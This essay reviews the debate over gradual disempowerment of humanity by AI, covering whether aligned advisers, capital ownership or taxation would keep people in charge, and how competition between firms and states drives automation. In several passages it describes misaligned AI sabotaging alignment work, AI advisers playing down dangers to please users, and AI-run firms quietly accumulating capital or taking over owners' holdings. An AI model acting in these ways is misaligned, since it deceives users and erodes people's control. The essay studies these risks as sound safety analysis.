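OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the five criteria identify dangers the company should prepare for in advance. The last criterion implies that people can put off preparing for a danger if it arrives slowly and they can repair the damage. The same idea supports a more general argument for postponing work on gradual disempowerment.

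An AI takeover, or a coup by people with powerful AI, might become obvious only when it was too late to stop. Whoever was behind it would also resist, so people have to prepare before they see clear signs. A slow loss of influence would give people more time. They could study it as it began in real companies and ministries, and respond more effectively than anyone could today. By then they might also have very capable AI systems to help, provided those systems weren't secretly working against them. As people lost more influence, more of them would want it back, and in the extreme case even presidents and billionaires would have a strong reason to act. If all this is right, today's researchers should concentrate on takeovers and coups.

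Parts of this argument are common. 80,000 Hours lists the hope that advanced AI will help as one reason someone might not consider gradual disempowerment a pressing problem. Carlsmith uses urgency to justify postponing a different question, whether controlling AI systems might wrong them. He writes that loss of control "seems more urgent and uncorrectable", but admits he is uneasy about the delay.

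thezvi is partly sympathetic, although he expects gradual disempowerment by default if alignment succeeds. He thinks it very unwise to rely on AI to solve alignment, because people would have to trust the systems before they knew how to make them trustworthy. Asking AI how to prevent gradual disempowerment avoids this difficulty, since alignment would already be solved. He says this "could work", though he doesn't want it to be the main plan. It would fail if people had already taken steps that they couldn't undo.

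Carlsmith also argues that if safe superintelligent systems tried their hardest and couldn't find a way to make even more powerful AI safe, people working alone wouldn't have done better. He doesn't say this about keeping people influential, but it seems equally true there. For example, someone could spend years designing a new constitution for the age of AI, and a superintelligence might be able to improve on it in an afternoon.

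In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit replies to alignment researchers who tell him that future aligned AI will solve the problem, and that if it can't, everyone is doomed anyway. He accepts that better thinking might solve it, but asks whom the AI would work for. A large company or a government would probably have built it, after years in which weaker AI systems had made people less important to that institution. That company or government might have little interest in restoring citizens' influence.

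### What waiting requires

Waiting can work only if people notice the loss, can still reverse it, and have enough power to insist on doing so. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the process may undermine the usual ways societies correct their mistakes and may cause harms that people can't easily recognise in advance. The second warning partly supports waiting, because people can't easily prepare for harms they don't yet recognise.

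Statistics alone are not enough for people to notice a slow loss of influence. Public figures show labour's share of US business output falling, but it is still unclear how much AI has contributed. People would also have to agree that something was badly wrong in a country with good incomes and little crime.

Some changes are hard to reverse even when everyone agrees they should be reversed. For example, a developer can't recall a model after people have downloaded it. thezvi thinks it's possible that DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that people could copy cheaply, had already removed every way out that humanity would be willing to take. This is an extreme view, and he doesn't claim it's likely.

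He also distinguishes the moment when people die out from the earlier moment when they can no longer realistically avoid it. He quotes davidad, who thought the earlier moment might be only one to five years away, while extinction would take 10 to 20 years because robotics is difficult. These are personal guesses, but if they are right, life could seem fairly normal after the last good chance to act had passed.

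People also need to still have power when they decide to use it, but they lose it as the signs of disempowerment become clearer. Suppose labour's share of income falls steadily from 60% to 10%. People agree that they have a problem at 50%, and strikes stop worrying the government at 20%. They then have to act while the share falls from 50% to 20%, and a faster fall gives them less time.

| Length of the whole decline | People agree on the problem | Strikes lose their force | Time to act |
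|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | Year 10 | Year 40 | 30 years |
| 10 years | Year 2 | Year 8 | 6 years |
| 5 years | Year 1 | Year 4 | 3 years |

These thresholds are invented, and strikes are only one source of power. Still, in the slowest case a country could try several bad remedies and still have time for a better one. In the fastest case, all the time it had to respond could fall between two US presidential elections. AI might help people respond faster, but it would also help anyone who wanted to keep the new arrangement.

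thezvi reports an estimate by Benjamin Todd, who summarised Kulveit and colleagues' argument, that the process could take perhaps five to ten years. The word "gradual" may make waiting sound safer than it is. The case for waiting is strong if the loss takes two generations, but weak if most of it happens within one or two terms of government. Someone who is unsure of the speed could reasonably leave the search for a complete remedy until later, but would still need to keep the ability to use one.

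### Why plans stop after alignment

thezvi divides the task into two phases. In Phase 1, people have to solve alignment, prevent catastrophic misuse and avoid related disasters. In Phase 2, they have to find a stable arrangement in which AI systems are far more capable than people at almost everything, and increasingly so, but people still effectively control the future. Alternatively, they could plan to give up control in a way that still turns out well for them. He considers that extremely difficult, especially if the loss of control is unintentional.

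A plan might stop after Phase 1 partly because that phase has a clear end point, such as researchers becoming confident in their AI systems or governments giving those systems some agreed powers. Phase 2 has no such end point, since an arrangement that keeps people influential for 20 years might fail in the twenty-first. An author who covers it has to explain why the arrangement would last.

An author may also doubt that humanity will reach Phase 2. Suppose the chance of getting through Phase 1 is 20%, and the chance of then getting through Phase 2 is 80%. The chance of getting through both is 16%. Adding ten percentage points to the first chance raises the total to 24%, while adding them to the second raises it only to 18%. If the two chances were reversed, the same improvement would help more in Phase 2. So if progress on each phase is equally easy, it makes sense for someone who expects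 a takeover to concentrate on preventing it.

Kokotajlo's estimate for Plan A implies an 85% chance of avoiding total catastrophe if governments follow the plan. The period after the handover would therefore deserve a lot of attention from a country that followed it.

The two phases may also overlap, since AI could replace most workers before anyone solves alignment for superintelligence. thezvi's own warning about irreversible steps suggests that Phase 2 can't wait until Phase 1 ends. A plan that covers only Phase 1 may therefore leave out work needed in the same years.

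Another stated reason for stopping there is that nobody knows how to get through Phase 2. 80,000 Hours mentions the lack of good solutions as a possible argument against treating the problem as pressing, and says it is unclear which measures would help most. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, and say they have no compelling vision of a society in which very capable AI and influential people coexist. thezvi is even less hopeful about their proposed measures.

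The lack of a remedy for slow loss of influence could justify spending money on a more tractable problem, but not calling the outcome a success. Carlsmith still counts a loss of control as failure, even though nobody has shown how to align superintelligence either.

### Passing the problem to someone else

In his post on shell games, Kulveit describes about a year and a half of conversations about gradual disempowerment. In a shell game, a swindler hides a pea under one of several shells and moves them around so that the pea never seems to be where the player looks. Kulveit borrows the comparison from an earlier post about alignment, in which the hard part of a proposal was always in whichever component nobody was examining.

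He finds the same pattern in how people respond to his argument. When he says that automation could reduce people's economic power, they reply that the state will redistribute income. When he says that a state may care less about people whose work and taxes it doesn't need, they reply that culture and democratic institutions will restrain it. When he says that AI could change the culture, they look for an economic or political solution. Each answer sounds reasonable on its own, but AI is making the economy, the state and culture all less dependent on people.

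Kulveit says this is especially common among people who specialise in one of these fields. Korinek and Lockwood's model of AI taxation illustrates how it can happen. The model assumes a government that cares about people's welfare, and an economist can reasonably leave political scientists to examine that assumption. But a political scientist might assume that citizens can pressure the government because it needs their work.

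Strengthening one system can also expose it to problems in another. Kulveit and colleagues point out that more direct democracy would give citizens more control over the state but also leave it more vulnerable to harmful changes in their beliefs.

Every large project divides its work, so a plan can leave a question to another field without evading it. But this fails if the other field's solution relies on influence that people have already lost. Shah and colleagues' decision to leave structural risks to new norms and institutions is reasonable if those institutions will still respond to people, but if AI has made them unresponsive, nobody has dealt with the problem.

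Kulveit also describes a "flinch", in which intelligent people follow the argument for a while and then turn to something more familiar. Some might debate whether machines will ever outcompete people at giving massages, and never discuss what happens to the state. Others say they have heard the argument before and equate it with an older one, such as Christiano's.

This is weak evidence, because it comes from one person's memory of conversations about his own work. Kulveit presents it as a subjective account that his co-authors haven't endorsed, and he concludes, "I don't know what's really going on here." A flinch is also hard to refute, since a listener who changes the subject may just be unconvinced.

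Commenters on the post offer simpler explanations. One says most people hear a short summary, think it is wrong and don't trust the source enough to read more. Another thinks readers have too many theories to choose from and too little time, so a recommendation from someone prestigious would help more than better arguments. A third finds the danger vaguer than other AI risks and wants a detailed account of how a state might change over the next five years. A fourth says people have long made similar complaints about new technology and have usually been wrong.

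Lack of time could explain why many people ignore the paper, but it can't explain why plans leave the problem out when the people writing them already understand it, as Carlsmith and Plan A's authors clearly do.

### Money and careers

Kulveit also blames incentives, arguing that AI companies have little to gain from their researchers thinking too hard about gradual disempowerment. Their founders started these companies because they worried about the power and technical dangers of AI, and they made their plans when influence over the technology seemed to be enough. It is unclear whether such companies could do much about a problem that lies mostly in the economy and the state.

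Kulveit's example is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He says it describes progress in biology in some detail but is extremely vague about what happens when the economy no longer needs people. He likes that the essay offers a positive vision, but he thinks it is harder for a company to ask where the whole effort leads even if everything works as intended.

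Researchers outside the companies also have incentives, because their careers, funding and contacts increasingly depend on established ways of thinking about AI risk. It is also hard to persuade funders to support work that combines economics, politics and culture. Kulveit guesses that fewer than ten economists take gradual disempowerment seriously. One commenter replies that this hardly matters, because academic economists have almost no influence on governments' AI policies.

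Developers have a financial interest in leaving the problem out because they profit from replacing workers. Kulveit and colleagues say that AI companies already have reasons to resist some regulation for the sake of future profits. But profit alone doesn't decide what goes into developers' plans, since they include other expensive precautions. OpenAI promises to stop developing a model that reaches a "Critical" level of danger until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The Free Press Journal reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

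A company that pauses temporarily can still sell its product afterwards, but a commitment to keep people in jobs that AI could do would permanently reduce its number of customers. Profit could therefore explain this omission better than it explains developers' safety frameworks in general. It doesn't explain why Plan A, written by forecasters, also accepts a country with almost no human workers. The forecasters expect the change to make nearly everyone rich, which could also appeal to someone with nothing to sell.

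## Would aligned AI systems prevent it on their own?

Some researchers leave gradual disempowerment out of their plans because they think solving alignment would prevent it. Several argued this publicly after Kulveit and colleagues' paper appeared, and some of its authors replied. Both sides expect AI to take over most work and worry that very few people could end up with most of the power. They disagree about whether everyone, including presidents and the owners of AI companies, could lose control while AI systems do as they're told.

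### The case that alignment is enough

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers a world in which each person can have an AI system aligned with them for little more than the price of an unaligned one. He expects people to ask these systems for advice. If a board was about to adopt a structure that would leave its own members powerless, an honest adviser would warn them and they would choose a different structure. Greenblatt finds it very hard to believe that people would have wise advisers and never consult them.

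People could keep power without making the decisions themselves. A shareholder could let an AI system run her company and vote on her behalf, and she would still have power as long as she ultimately decided how to spend the profits. Greenblatt expects owners to insist on keeping that control. He thinks nearly all of them would refuse to hand their company to an AI system that served the company's mission instead of them.

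Under this argument, some humans would stay in charge even without goodwill or cooperation, as long as board members wanted to keep their own power. Greenblatt accepts that everyone else might be out of work, and that many people could die in conflicts along the way. But he thinks the people in charge could keep the rest of humanity alive very cheaply. He estimates that feeding everyone today would cost about 1% of economic output, and that percentage would fall as the economy grew.

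John Wentworth, who works on alignment theory, objects to thezvi's claim that AI systems would gradually disempower humanity even if people solved alignment. He argues that "corrigible" AI would solve this problem. Wentworth uses the word for a system that behaves like a part of its user, a stronger requirement than the usual one that people can correct the system. He compares such a system to prosthetic legs, which let the user go where she likes, and an independent AI agent to a sedan chair, whose passenger depends on the people carrying her. Wentworth admits that nobody yet has a technical plan for building the kind of corrigible AI he describes.

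One of the paper's authors replied that even perfect personal representatives might not solve problems that people have to solve together. If several small states in an arms race each had a superhuman AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate a treaty, or they might invent new threats and commitments that make a treaty harder to reach. He said he wasn't certain, and that his view depended on whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone gets smarter at once. Nobody knows which is true, and Wentworth's comparison to legs doesn't help much, because a better ability is of limited use when everyone competing for the same thing has it.

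Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, made the most detailed case against the paper, in notes he called very rough. On the economy, he points out that people own the capital, so they would receive all the income if AI systems earned no wages. If the systems did earn wages, anyone could make more copies of them, so competition should push their pay down to the cost of running them and leave them nothing to save. Governments could also tax the systems' income at more than 50%.

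AI systems may produce most of what people read and watch, but Davidson expects people with money to decide what succeeds. People harmed by AI content would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. He also expects human officials to keep their formal powers. Perhaps a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and countries, and he can't see why they would all let competition or cultural change disempower them when they could ask truthful AI systems where events were heading.

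Davidson therefore thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment involve either misaligned AI or a concentration of power among people. He would presumably want to know who owns the AI firms in the invented country, and whether those owners could free the disputed land if they chose to. He grants that a coherent story exists in which everyone loses control despite alignment, but guesses that it is one-tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Its absolute probability depends on how likely those other dangers are. Someone who gave them a 30% chance would give this story 3%, which is still high for a permanent loss.

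David Krueger, who co-wrote the paper, complained that Davidson was holding the argument to too high a standard, since a danger can deserve attention even if it is less likely than a takeover. Davidson agreed and qualified his summary. Another participant put the chance of something like gradual disempowerment at around 40%, but his figure also covered extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy, so it doesn't contradict Davidson's guess.

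### Aligned with whom?

Kulveit responded by asking Greenblatt whom he means by the "we" who will ask for advice. Companies and governments develop and use most AI systems, and Kulveit expects those systems to serve the institutions that run them. Greenblatt concedes that people would be in trouble if developers aligned every AI system with the mission of some organisation, but he doesn't expect the people who control organisations to allow it. Much of their disagreement is therefore about a prediction that alignment research can't settle, namely whom AI systems will serve.

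Kulveit imagines a citizen who asks her AI adviser whether she is losing her influence. The adviser confirms that she is and explains that only a massive reform of the government would help. It can't advise her on destabilising the government, because that would be illegal and systems loyal to the government are watching, so it offers her mental health advice instead. The adviser is honest and does what the organisation behind it intends.

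He also doubts that the people at the top are in control. He thinks a chief executive or prime minister mostly does what the institution needs and receives status, money and some power in return. If that is true, an AI system could serve a company faithfully without serving anyone in it. If a chief executive wanted the system to stop pursuing growth, the board might prefer the system's judgement to hers.

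Kulveit sees two possibilities for AI systems in government. They might serve the American state in general, in which case no individual would direct them and politicians would end up approving whatever they propose. Or they might serve particular people, such as the president, which would turn the republic into a personal dictatorship. He expects both citizens and the rest of the state to fight that.

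Davidson asks why officials wouldn't see the first outcome coming and change the systems' goals. He also asks why a system aligned with the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people. Kulveit's side has only a partial answer. One of the paper's authors describes a government that builds a slightly superhuman AI system for its own use. Some officials want it to care about world peace and others want it to put the nation first, so they give it a muddled mix of instructions. Rival factions keep editing them, and the system ends up trying to expand some part of the government to everyone else's detriment. Nobody planned this, but the factions could still edit the instructions again. The example therefore shows how people might waste their control, but is less clear about how they would lose it.

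Formal office can outlast real power. Kulveit's example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Medieval kings had a large say in customs duties and could spend the money, while today's king has little to do with either. A critic replied that the kings were forced to give up their power. Charles I was executed after trying to overrule Parliament, James II lost his throne, and later kings gave way after seeing what had happened to their predecessors. The critic thought this resembled AI systems violently taking over a few countries while the rest surrendered. The monarchy is therefore poor evidence for a peaceful loss of power, but it is still a reason not to rely on formal titles.

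### When people get what they ask for

Even an adviser that serves one person faithfully can give only limited help if that person doesn't want to listen. The researcher Steve Byrnes calls the pessimistic version of this idea a law of conservation of wisdom: if people lack wisdom, an AI system that satisfies their preferences won't create it.

People's wishes conflict. A man may want to have some influence in 20 years but not want to hear that the policies he supports are destroying it. An assistant that avoids the subject is doing what he wants, though one that keeps raising it might serve him better. But if it keeps raising the subject, its developer has decided which of his wishes count, and he has less control than Wentworth's comparison suggests. Users in Sharma and colleagues' study tended to like conversations that seemed to mislead them, so this conflict may be quite common.

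A sceptic can answer that some people will listen and keep their influence. If only 1% of people took good advice, humanity might lose about 99% of its influence over the distant future, but the loss would happen once rather than continue until nothing was left. Byrnes points out that relying on the people who listen works badly when nearly everyone has to act well. A dangerous race would continue, for example, if half the relevant leaders let their advisers negotiate an end to it and the other half thought the idea was stupid.

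Kulveit also thinks Davidson underestimates how much producers of culture can change what consumers want. He says anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan have influenced right-wing debate in the United States, although the people behind them have almost no economic power. Davidson replies that humans will own the AI systems that produce culture.

Another critic suggests that people may not need to control much of the available computing power. If a tiny fraction of it can make content about as engaging as content can be, groups that favour human control could compete with opponents who have 99 times as much, and people would choose whichever message they found more appealing. This is plausible for entertainment, where viewers have limited time. It is less reassuring if the side with more computing power can also decide what viewers see.

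Krueger raises a harder case, in which people understand the danger and accept it. An aligned assistant might truthfully tell its user that it can build a successor that would put her ahead of her rivals, but that it is only 90% sure the successor would be aligned. If she accepts seven such offers, and each successor has an independent 90% chance of being aligned, the chance that all seven are aligned is below 50%.

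That story ends with ordinary misaligned AI, so Davidson could reasonably count it as a route to a takeover. In another of Krueger's examples, a powerful person accepts a deal in which she stays rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which her AI system takes over everything she controls and does as it pleases. This case is harder to classify because she gets exactly what she agreed to. If many people make such deals, others may have to do the same to keep up, though how many would depend on how much they would lose by refusing.

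### Would owning capital keep people in charge?

Davidson's economic argument assumes that people who own capital will keep it and be able to direct it. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge had already argued against both assumptions, using the history of Europe's landed aristocracy.

Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats controlled politics and owned nearly all the capital, most of it farmland. Within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players at most, in some countries without any violence. This happened even though industry needed enormous investments in factories, canals and railways, which should have favored the people with the most capital.

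Landed aristocrats fell behind partly because the valuable kinds of capital changed. Factories brought in much more than land did, and a successful owner could build another, so industrialists who started with far less soon overtook the landowners. Aristocrats could have sold their estates and invested in industry, but they would have had to know where to invest. Most of the growth went to new firms. Many of these began with a small loan and grew by reinvesting their profits, so outsiders had little chance to buy a share.

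Landowners also didn't know what to charge industrialists. A landlord knew roughly how much wheat a field would yield, so he could take nearly all the surplus as rent. He didn't know what a steel mill on the same field would earn, so he charged the market price and the industrialist kept the rest. Millidge expects AI systems to build up their own capital in the same way, through deals whose value people don't recognize.

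He argues that even small losses add up. If existing owners lose 1% of the economy to newcomers in each round of growth, their share shrinks geometrically, halving after about 69 rounds. Faster growth shortens the rounds. The calculation assumes that none of the lost share returns. If AI-run firms also overpaid for land that people owned, or paid taxes to them, the human share could settle well above zero.

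Millidge's last reason is the most relevant to alignment. Shareholders can usually stop a company's managers from doing something terrible, but they rarely direct the business, because the managers know far more about it and care about it more. AI managers would be even faster and better informed. Millidge thinks people might lose practical control of their companies long before they stopped owning them.

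A reader commenting on Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* objected that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average. Others replied that this leaves out the families who lost everything to revolution, conquest or land reform. Either way, the heirs' wealth doesn't contradict Millidge, because he accepts that nearly everyone might live in great abundance while humanity's share of the economy approaches zero, and he expects people's political power to last longer than their economic power.

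Another reader made the stronger objection that the aristocrats' managers and workers had interests of their own. If aristocrats had owned 90% of the capital, and 90% of industrialists and workers had been devoted to making them richer, the aristocrats would probably have kept most of their wealth. If people can align AI systems with themselves without making the systems less competitive, they can have managers who are just as devoted and who would also tell them what a steel mill is worth. This seems right, so the aristocracy's decline is better evidence about what happens when alignment is incomplete than about what happens when it is solved.

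Some people still face legal obstacles to owning a share of the growth. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on the economist Philip Trammell's blog, points out that Americans couldn't invest directly in Elon Musk's company xAI through their retirement accounts, while the sultan of Oman could. But such rules would restrict AI investors at least as much as human ones, so they would mainly concentrate wealth among people who have access, which supports Davidson's argument.

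Moving from wages to capital income would also make people more vulnerable. Kulveit argues that people would need the state even more than they do now, because the state enforces property rights. Davidson replied that they already depend on it completely. A colleague answered for Kulveit that someone who loses her savings today can still work, while a pensioner who loses her pension might starve. Wages therefore protect people when other institutions fail, and owning shares doesn't replace that protection.

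### Wealth shares in numbers

A simple example helps separate ownership from control. Suppose people hold 90% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 20% a year. AI-run enterprises that no person directs hold the other 10%, and their wealth grows by 30% a year. After *t* years, the ratio of people's wealth to the enterprises' is 9 × (1.2 ÷ 1.3)^*t*.

Now suppose a tax takes half of the enterprises' returns each year and the money goes to people, who invest it. The enterprises then grow by only 15% a year, while people's wealth grows by 20% plus the transfers.

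| Year | People's share without the tax | People's share with the tax |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 80% | 94% |
| 20 | 64% | 96% |
| 30 | 45% | 98% |
| 40 | 27% | 98% |

Without the tax, people own less than half of everything after about 27 years. After 40 years they are also nearly 1,500 times richer than at the start, so they are disempowered only in relative terms and are far from poor. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* makes a similar point about comfort, calculating that if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to foreigners, that wealth would have to double 16 times before the gift was worth $500,000 to each person on Earth. At 20% growth a year, this would take about 61 years.

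The result depends a lot on the gap between the two growth rates. If the enterprises grew by 21% a year instead of 30%, people would keep the majority for about 265 years. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog, describes an argument that there would be no gap, because equally good AI advisers would earn everyone the same return. That argument is about rich and poor people, but if it also applied to AI-run enterprises, people would keep their 90% forever. However, people might fall behind anyway, because they spend part of their returns on living well while the enterprises reinvest everything.

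The tax doesn't need to be as high as 50%. With these growth rates, people's share of wealth eventually settles at three times the tax rate. A 10% tax leaves them with 30%, a 20% tax leaves them with 60%, and a 30% tax keeps them at 90%. If the rate is a third or more, the enterprises' share gradually shrinks towards zero.

Even if the 50% tax were introduced only in year 40, by the same arithmetic people would own more than half of all wealth again within five years. But people, who would own only 27% of the world's wealth by then, would have to impose a heavy tax on enterprises that own 73% and could pay for election campaigns or move to another country. *Capital in the 22nd Century* argues that a tax on capital would have to be global and highly progressive to stop inequality between people from becoming extreme. A tax on these enterprises would probably have to be global too.

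Davidson suggests a way to avoid renewing such payments every year. The state would tax AI to give everyone a sum of money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. This might make people less dependent on the next government's generosity, but a single transfer wouldn't close the gap in growth. If people in the example received half of the enterprises' wealth at the start, they would lose their majority nine years later than without the transfer.

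Greenblatt would probably question the example's assumption that a tenth of the world's wealth belongs to enterprises nobody directs. He thinks some organisations might act independently and even take resources, but he expects courts and the rest of society to contain them. Davidson sees no reason why competition would lead AI systems to own capital, since an owner can let her systems earn as much as possible unsupervised and still keep the money. Millidge himself sees little economic incentive to build fully independent AI agents, but he fears they might arise through mistakes, malice, or firms granting their systems more and more autonomy, and he wants regulation to prevent this. A reader of his essay disagreed about the incentive, arguing that an agent is worth more to an employer if it can pursue long-term goals.

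Such enterprises might also be hard to see in official statistics. A company with only human shareholders could let its AI managers spend all its profit on more chips and never pay a dividend, and the statistics would still count all its wealth as human-owned. Davidson finds it an interesting possibility that AI systems could blur the line between spending on production and spending for their own purposes, which he notes would also avoid tax. Shareholders who still controlled the board could demand a dividend, but if their votes no longer had any effect, owning all the shares would hardly matter.

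### Partly aligned AI

Kulveit says his argument holds if "aligned" means that an AI system does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He agrees that the argument would fail if "aligned" meant doing what all of humanity would want after ideal reflection. Davidson disagrees with the argument even under the weaker definition. But he takes the danger more seriously if AI systems fall somewhat short of that definition, and he tried to construct the best version of the argument for such systems himself.

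In Davidson's scenario, AI systems don't seek power, but they don't fully represent their users' interests either. About 20 leading AI companies are spread across several rival blocs, and hundreds of other firms adapt those companies' models. People who hand more decisions to AI get ahead, and they adopt beliefs that justify handing over those decisions. Some come to think that AI systems have a right to pursue their own preferences, however pointless. Others stop caring about anything more than 20 years away.

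Many of these people don't want to hear that humanity is losing its future, so companies sell them AI systems that play down the danger. A minority insists on truthful AI and invests carefully, but its members start fewer AI companies and their share shrinks. In the end, anyone who wants to compete has to use superintelligent systems that devote more than 99% of the resources to their own goals and only a tiny amount to the user's.

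Leaders fail to stop this partly because there are hundreds of them, and partly because they don't expect to die and have come to believe that nothing is being lost. They also can't check one another's AI, because a country would have to let a rival's AI system inspect its data and code, and it fears that system would pass on its secrets.

The scenario doesn't show that alignment would be insufficient, because its systems aren't aligned even in the modest sense. But it describes a way for everyone to lose control without a takeover, which a developer would miss if it tested its models only for power-seeking. Davidson found the story more convincing than he expected, but he doubts that culture would change so much. Big cultural changes often happen because older people die, and he expects people in this future to live much longer. One reply was that old people usually lose their cultural influence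 well before they die, once they stop working and lose touch, and that gradual disempowerment would do the same to nearly everybody.

Davidson also doubts that AI could stay partly aligned for long. Companies could have millions of superintelligent systems work on alignment for years, thinking more than a hundred times faster than people. If those systems were reasonably well aligned, they would make some progress, their successors would make more, and the problem would disappear. If they were badly misaligned, they might sabotage the work, which is the familiar takeover risk. Some systems might instead care only about scoring well, and neither help much nor hide what they were doing. He thinks people would probably notice this and try to fix it, though they might accidentally create a system that does seek power.

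People who share Kulveit's outlook expect alignment to improve gradually, without reaching a point where researchers can call it finished. A system might look perfectly aligned for years while doing harm that becomes visible only over decades. Companies might also build AI that is excellent at profitable work but mediocre at foreseeing slow social damage, because it is hard to train a system on questions that take decades to answer. Davidson concedes that working out what people would want after careful thought may remain difficult, and could get harder as AI systems take on more complicated tasks.

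Partial alignment could also last because companies choose it. Davidson considers a world where developers know how to make truthful AI but don't sell it, because it tells customers things they dislike and makes the developer look bad. Sharma and colleagues' test of a preference model slightly supports this idea, since it suggested that training for users' approval might not correct the problem.

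Davidson thinks commercial pressure against truthfulness is unlikely to be strong enough for this. AI has to be accurate wherever customers can check it, and that accuracy may carry over to questions they can't check. A developer's employees would also have good reasons to want an honest model, and could keep one for their own use. That would help them protect their influence but do much less for the voters in the invented country.

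## Can any single plan withstand competitive pressure?

The minister in the invented country won't allow housing on the disputed land because she expects the country to fall behind its rivals if she did. If she is right, no plan her country adopts alone will free the land, because she is refusing in response to what other countries do.

Kulveit and colleagues rely on a general version of this reasoning, which has four steps:

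1. Keeping people in charge costs something, such as money, speed or military strength.
2. Rivals who don't bear this cost gain an advantage.
3. Those who gain the advantage eventually displace those who resist.
4. A plan that binds only one company or country therefore fails, because that company or country either abandons the plan or stops mattering.

"Gradual Disempowerment" suggests that governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, stop AI systems from owning property, or tax AI income to subsidise people's work. Each measure would sacrifice some of what AI could produce, and the greater that loss, the more a company would gain by evading the measure. Suppose a law requires a person to approve every loan. A bank could comply by having one employee approve 4,000 loans a day, which leaves about seven seconds for each, too little time to judge any of them.

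A country that enforced the law strictly would stop this trick, but its banks would be slower than foreign ones. If enough countries gave up the benefits of AI to keep their people influential, the strongest economies might end up in the countries whose people had the least power. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits on AI's influence as mostly stopgaps, whose success depends on international coordination. They cite Allan Dafoe's 2015 argument that people can make uncompetitive choices for a while, but economic and military competition constrains what happens on a larger scale.

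The third of the four steps is the least secure. Many firms survive for decades despite being less efficient than their rivals, and a country that grows more slowly than its neighbour doesn't usually disappear. The argument holds only if resisting creates a disadvantage that is large or keeps accumulating.

### Competition between states

Companies in one country can ask their government to impose the same rules on all of them, but governments have no comparable authority above them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states in this position put their own strength first, even if none of them wants to dominate the others, because threats can appear without warning and help may not come. It also says automated labour could become a source of economic competitiveness. If so, a state that kept people in jobs for their own sake would weaken itself relative to its rivals.

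*Anarchy as Architect* (Morgan MacInnes and co-authors, International Studies Quarterly, 2024) applies similar reasoning to states, arguing that competitive pressure strongly influences how far they support human flourishing. Kulveit and colleagues quote its claim that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". An invention that looks beneficial can therefore make people worse off if it helps unequal societies compete. Suppose a new weapon lets a small professional army defeat a large army of conscripts. A state that had won its conscripts' loyalty by giving them the vote would lose its advantage over one that gave them nothing.

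The same theory explains why competition has sometimes helped people. Rulers who needed soldiers and taxes made concessions to get them, as Tilly describes in the case of English kings. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that competition without coercion has been a major force for human progress, but warns that it could make societies hand functions to AI whether or not people benefit in the long run. Competition becomes dangerous when the most effective way to run a country no longer involves treating its people well.

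Some historical evidence indicates that rivalry speeds up the adoption of technology. *Technological change and the international system* finds in two centuries of data that countries adopted new technology faster when power was less concentrated among states, and attributes this to governments' fear of attack or coercion by other countries. That suggests a world with several rival AI powers would automate faster than a world with one. But many countries extended the vote during the same two centuries, so rapid adoption evidently didn't have to deprive people of influence.

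### Repairs that shift the burden

A government that can't keep people in work could compensate them instead. In the earlier tax illustration, an economy produces 100 units of income a year and labour's share falls from 60 units to 10. Workers' after-tax income drops from about 43 units to 7, and the state can make up the difference by paying them 36 units a year.

Workers are no poorer than before, but they now depend on the government for the 36 units it pays them, which they risk losing if they anger it. The government no longer depends on the 17 units they used to pay in tax, which it risked losing if it angered them.

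Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because redistribution repairs the economy by relying more heavily on the state.

Redistribution also leaves the country more exposed to competition. The state in the illustration would have to tax capital at about 58% to pay for both its existing services and the new payments. A rival without these payments could provide the same services with a tax of 18%, so owners who could move their capital would have a good reason to do so. The difference shrinks if AI makes the country much richer. If total income grew tenfold while wages and the cost of services and payments stayed the same, a capital tax of about 5% would cover both. The payments would therefore be hardest to sustain early on, before growth had lowered the tax rate needed to fund them.

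A loss of influence can also spread from one part of society to another when no one is trying to repair it. The bank that has one employee approving 4,000 loans a day might spend some of its savings on lobbying until the government drops the rule. It might then advertise that human loan officers are slow and prejudiced. If the public came to believe this, the benefits ministry would find it easier to replace its own officials.

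According to Kulveit and colleagues, the links between the economy, culture and the state don't inherently favour human values. Cultural narratives have helped justify legal discrimination, for example, and governments have used their control of information to make seizing property look legitimate. AI systems might be better than people at finding ways to exploit these links.

However, links that don't favour human values don't inherently work against them. A state that still answers to its voters could tax AI companies and spend the money on schools and independent newspapers, which would help voters keep the state honest. For things to get worse overall, people in all three systems must have reasons to give AI more influence. Kulveit and his co-authors think they already do. Besides companies and governments, they mention people with AI partners who try to reduce the stigma. If they are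 right about these incentives, the links could speed up the process but wouldn't be enough to start it.

Even a plan that every country adopts could be undone. A worldwide tax on AI could keep everyone's income up while AI systems took over the police and most of what people read. Whoever controlled those systems could then change the tax.

### Can a cautious group keep up?

Greenblatt disputes the first step of the argument, at least for a world that has solved alignment. He imagines two AI companies at the start of a period of very rapid progress. People at the first only want AI systems descended from their own to have power, while people at the second want to stay in charge themselves.

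If alignment is solved, the cautious company's AI systems can pursue power in exactly the same way as the other company's. They need only spend a tiny fraction of their resources on keeping the company's people alive, and let those people decide how to use the rest in the long run. If only one company can win, and the winner depends on a head start that either company is equally likely to have, with any length up to three months equally likely, the cautious company wins almost half the time.

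Caution is a much greater disadvantage if alignment isn't solved. Greenblatt supposes that the second company stops for a month to work on it, with a 50% chance of success. The company then needs a head start of more than a month, which it has in a third of cases, so it wins with people still in charge in only one case out of six. He regards the delay as a one-time setback, and he thinks the company's failure would be a failure of alignment, not the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

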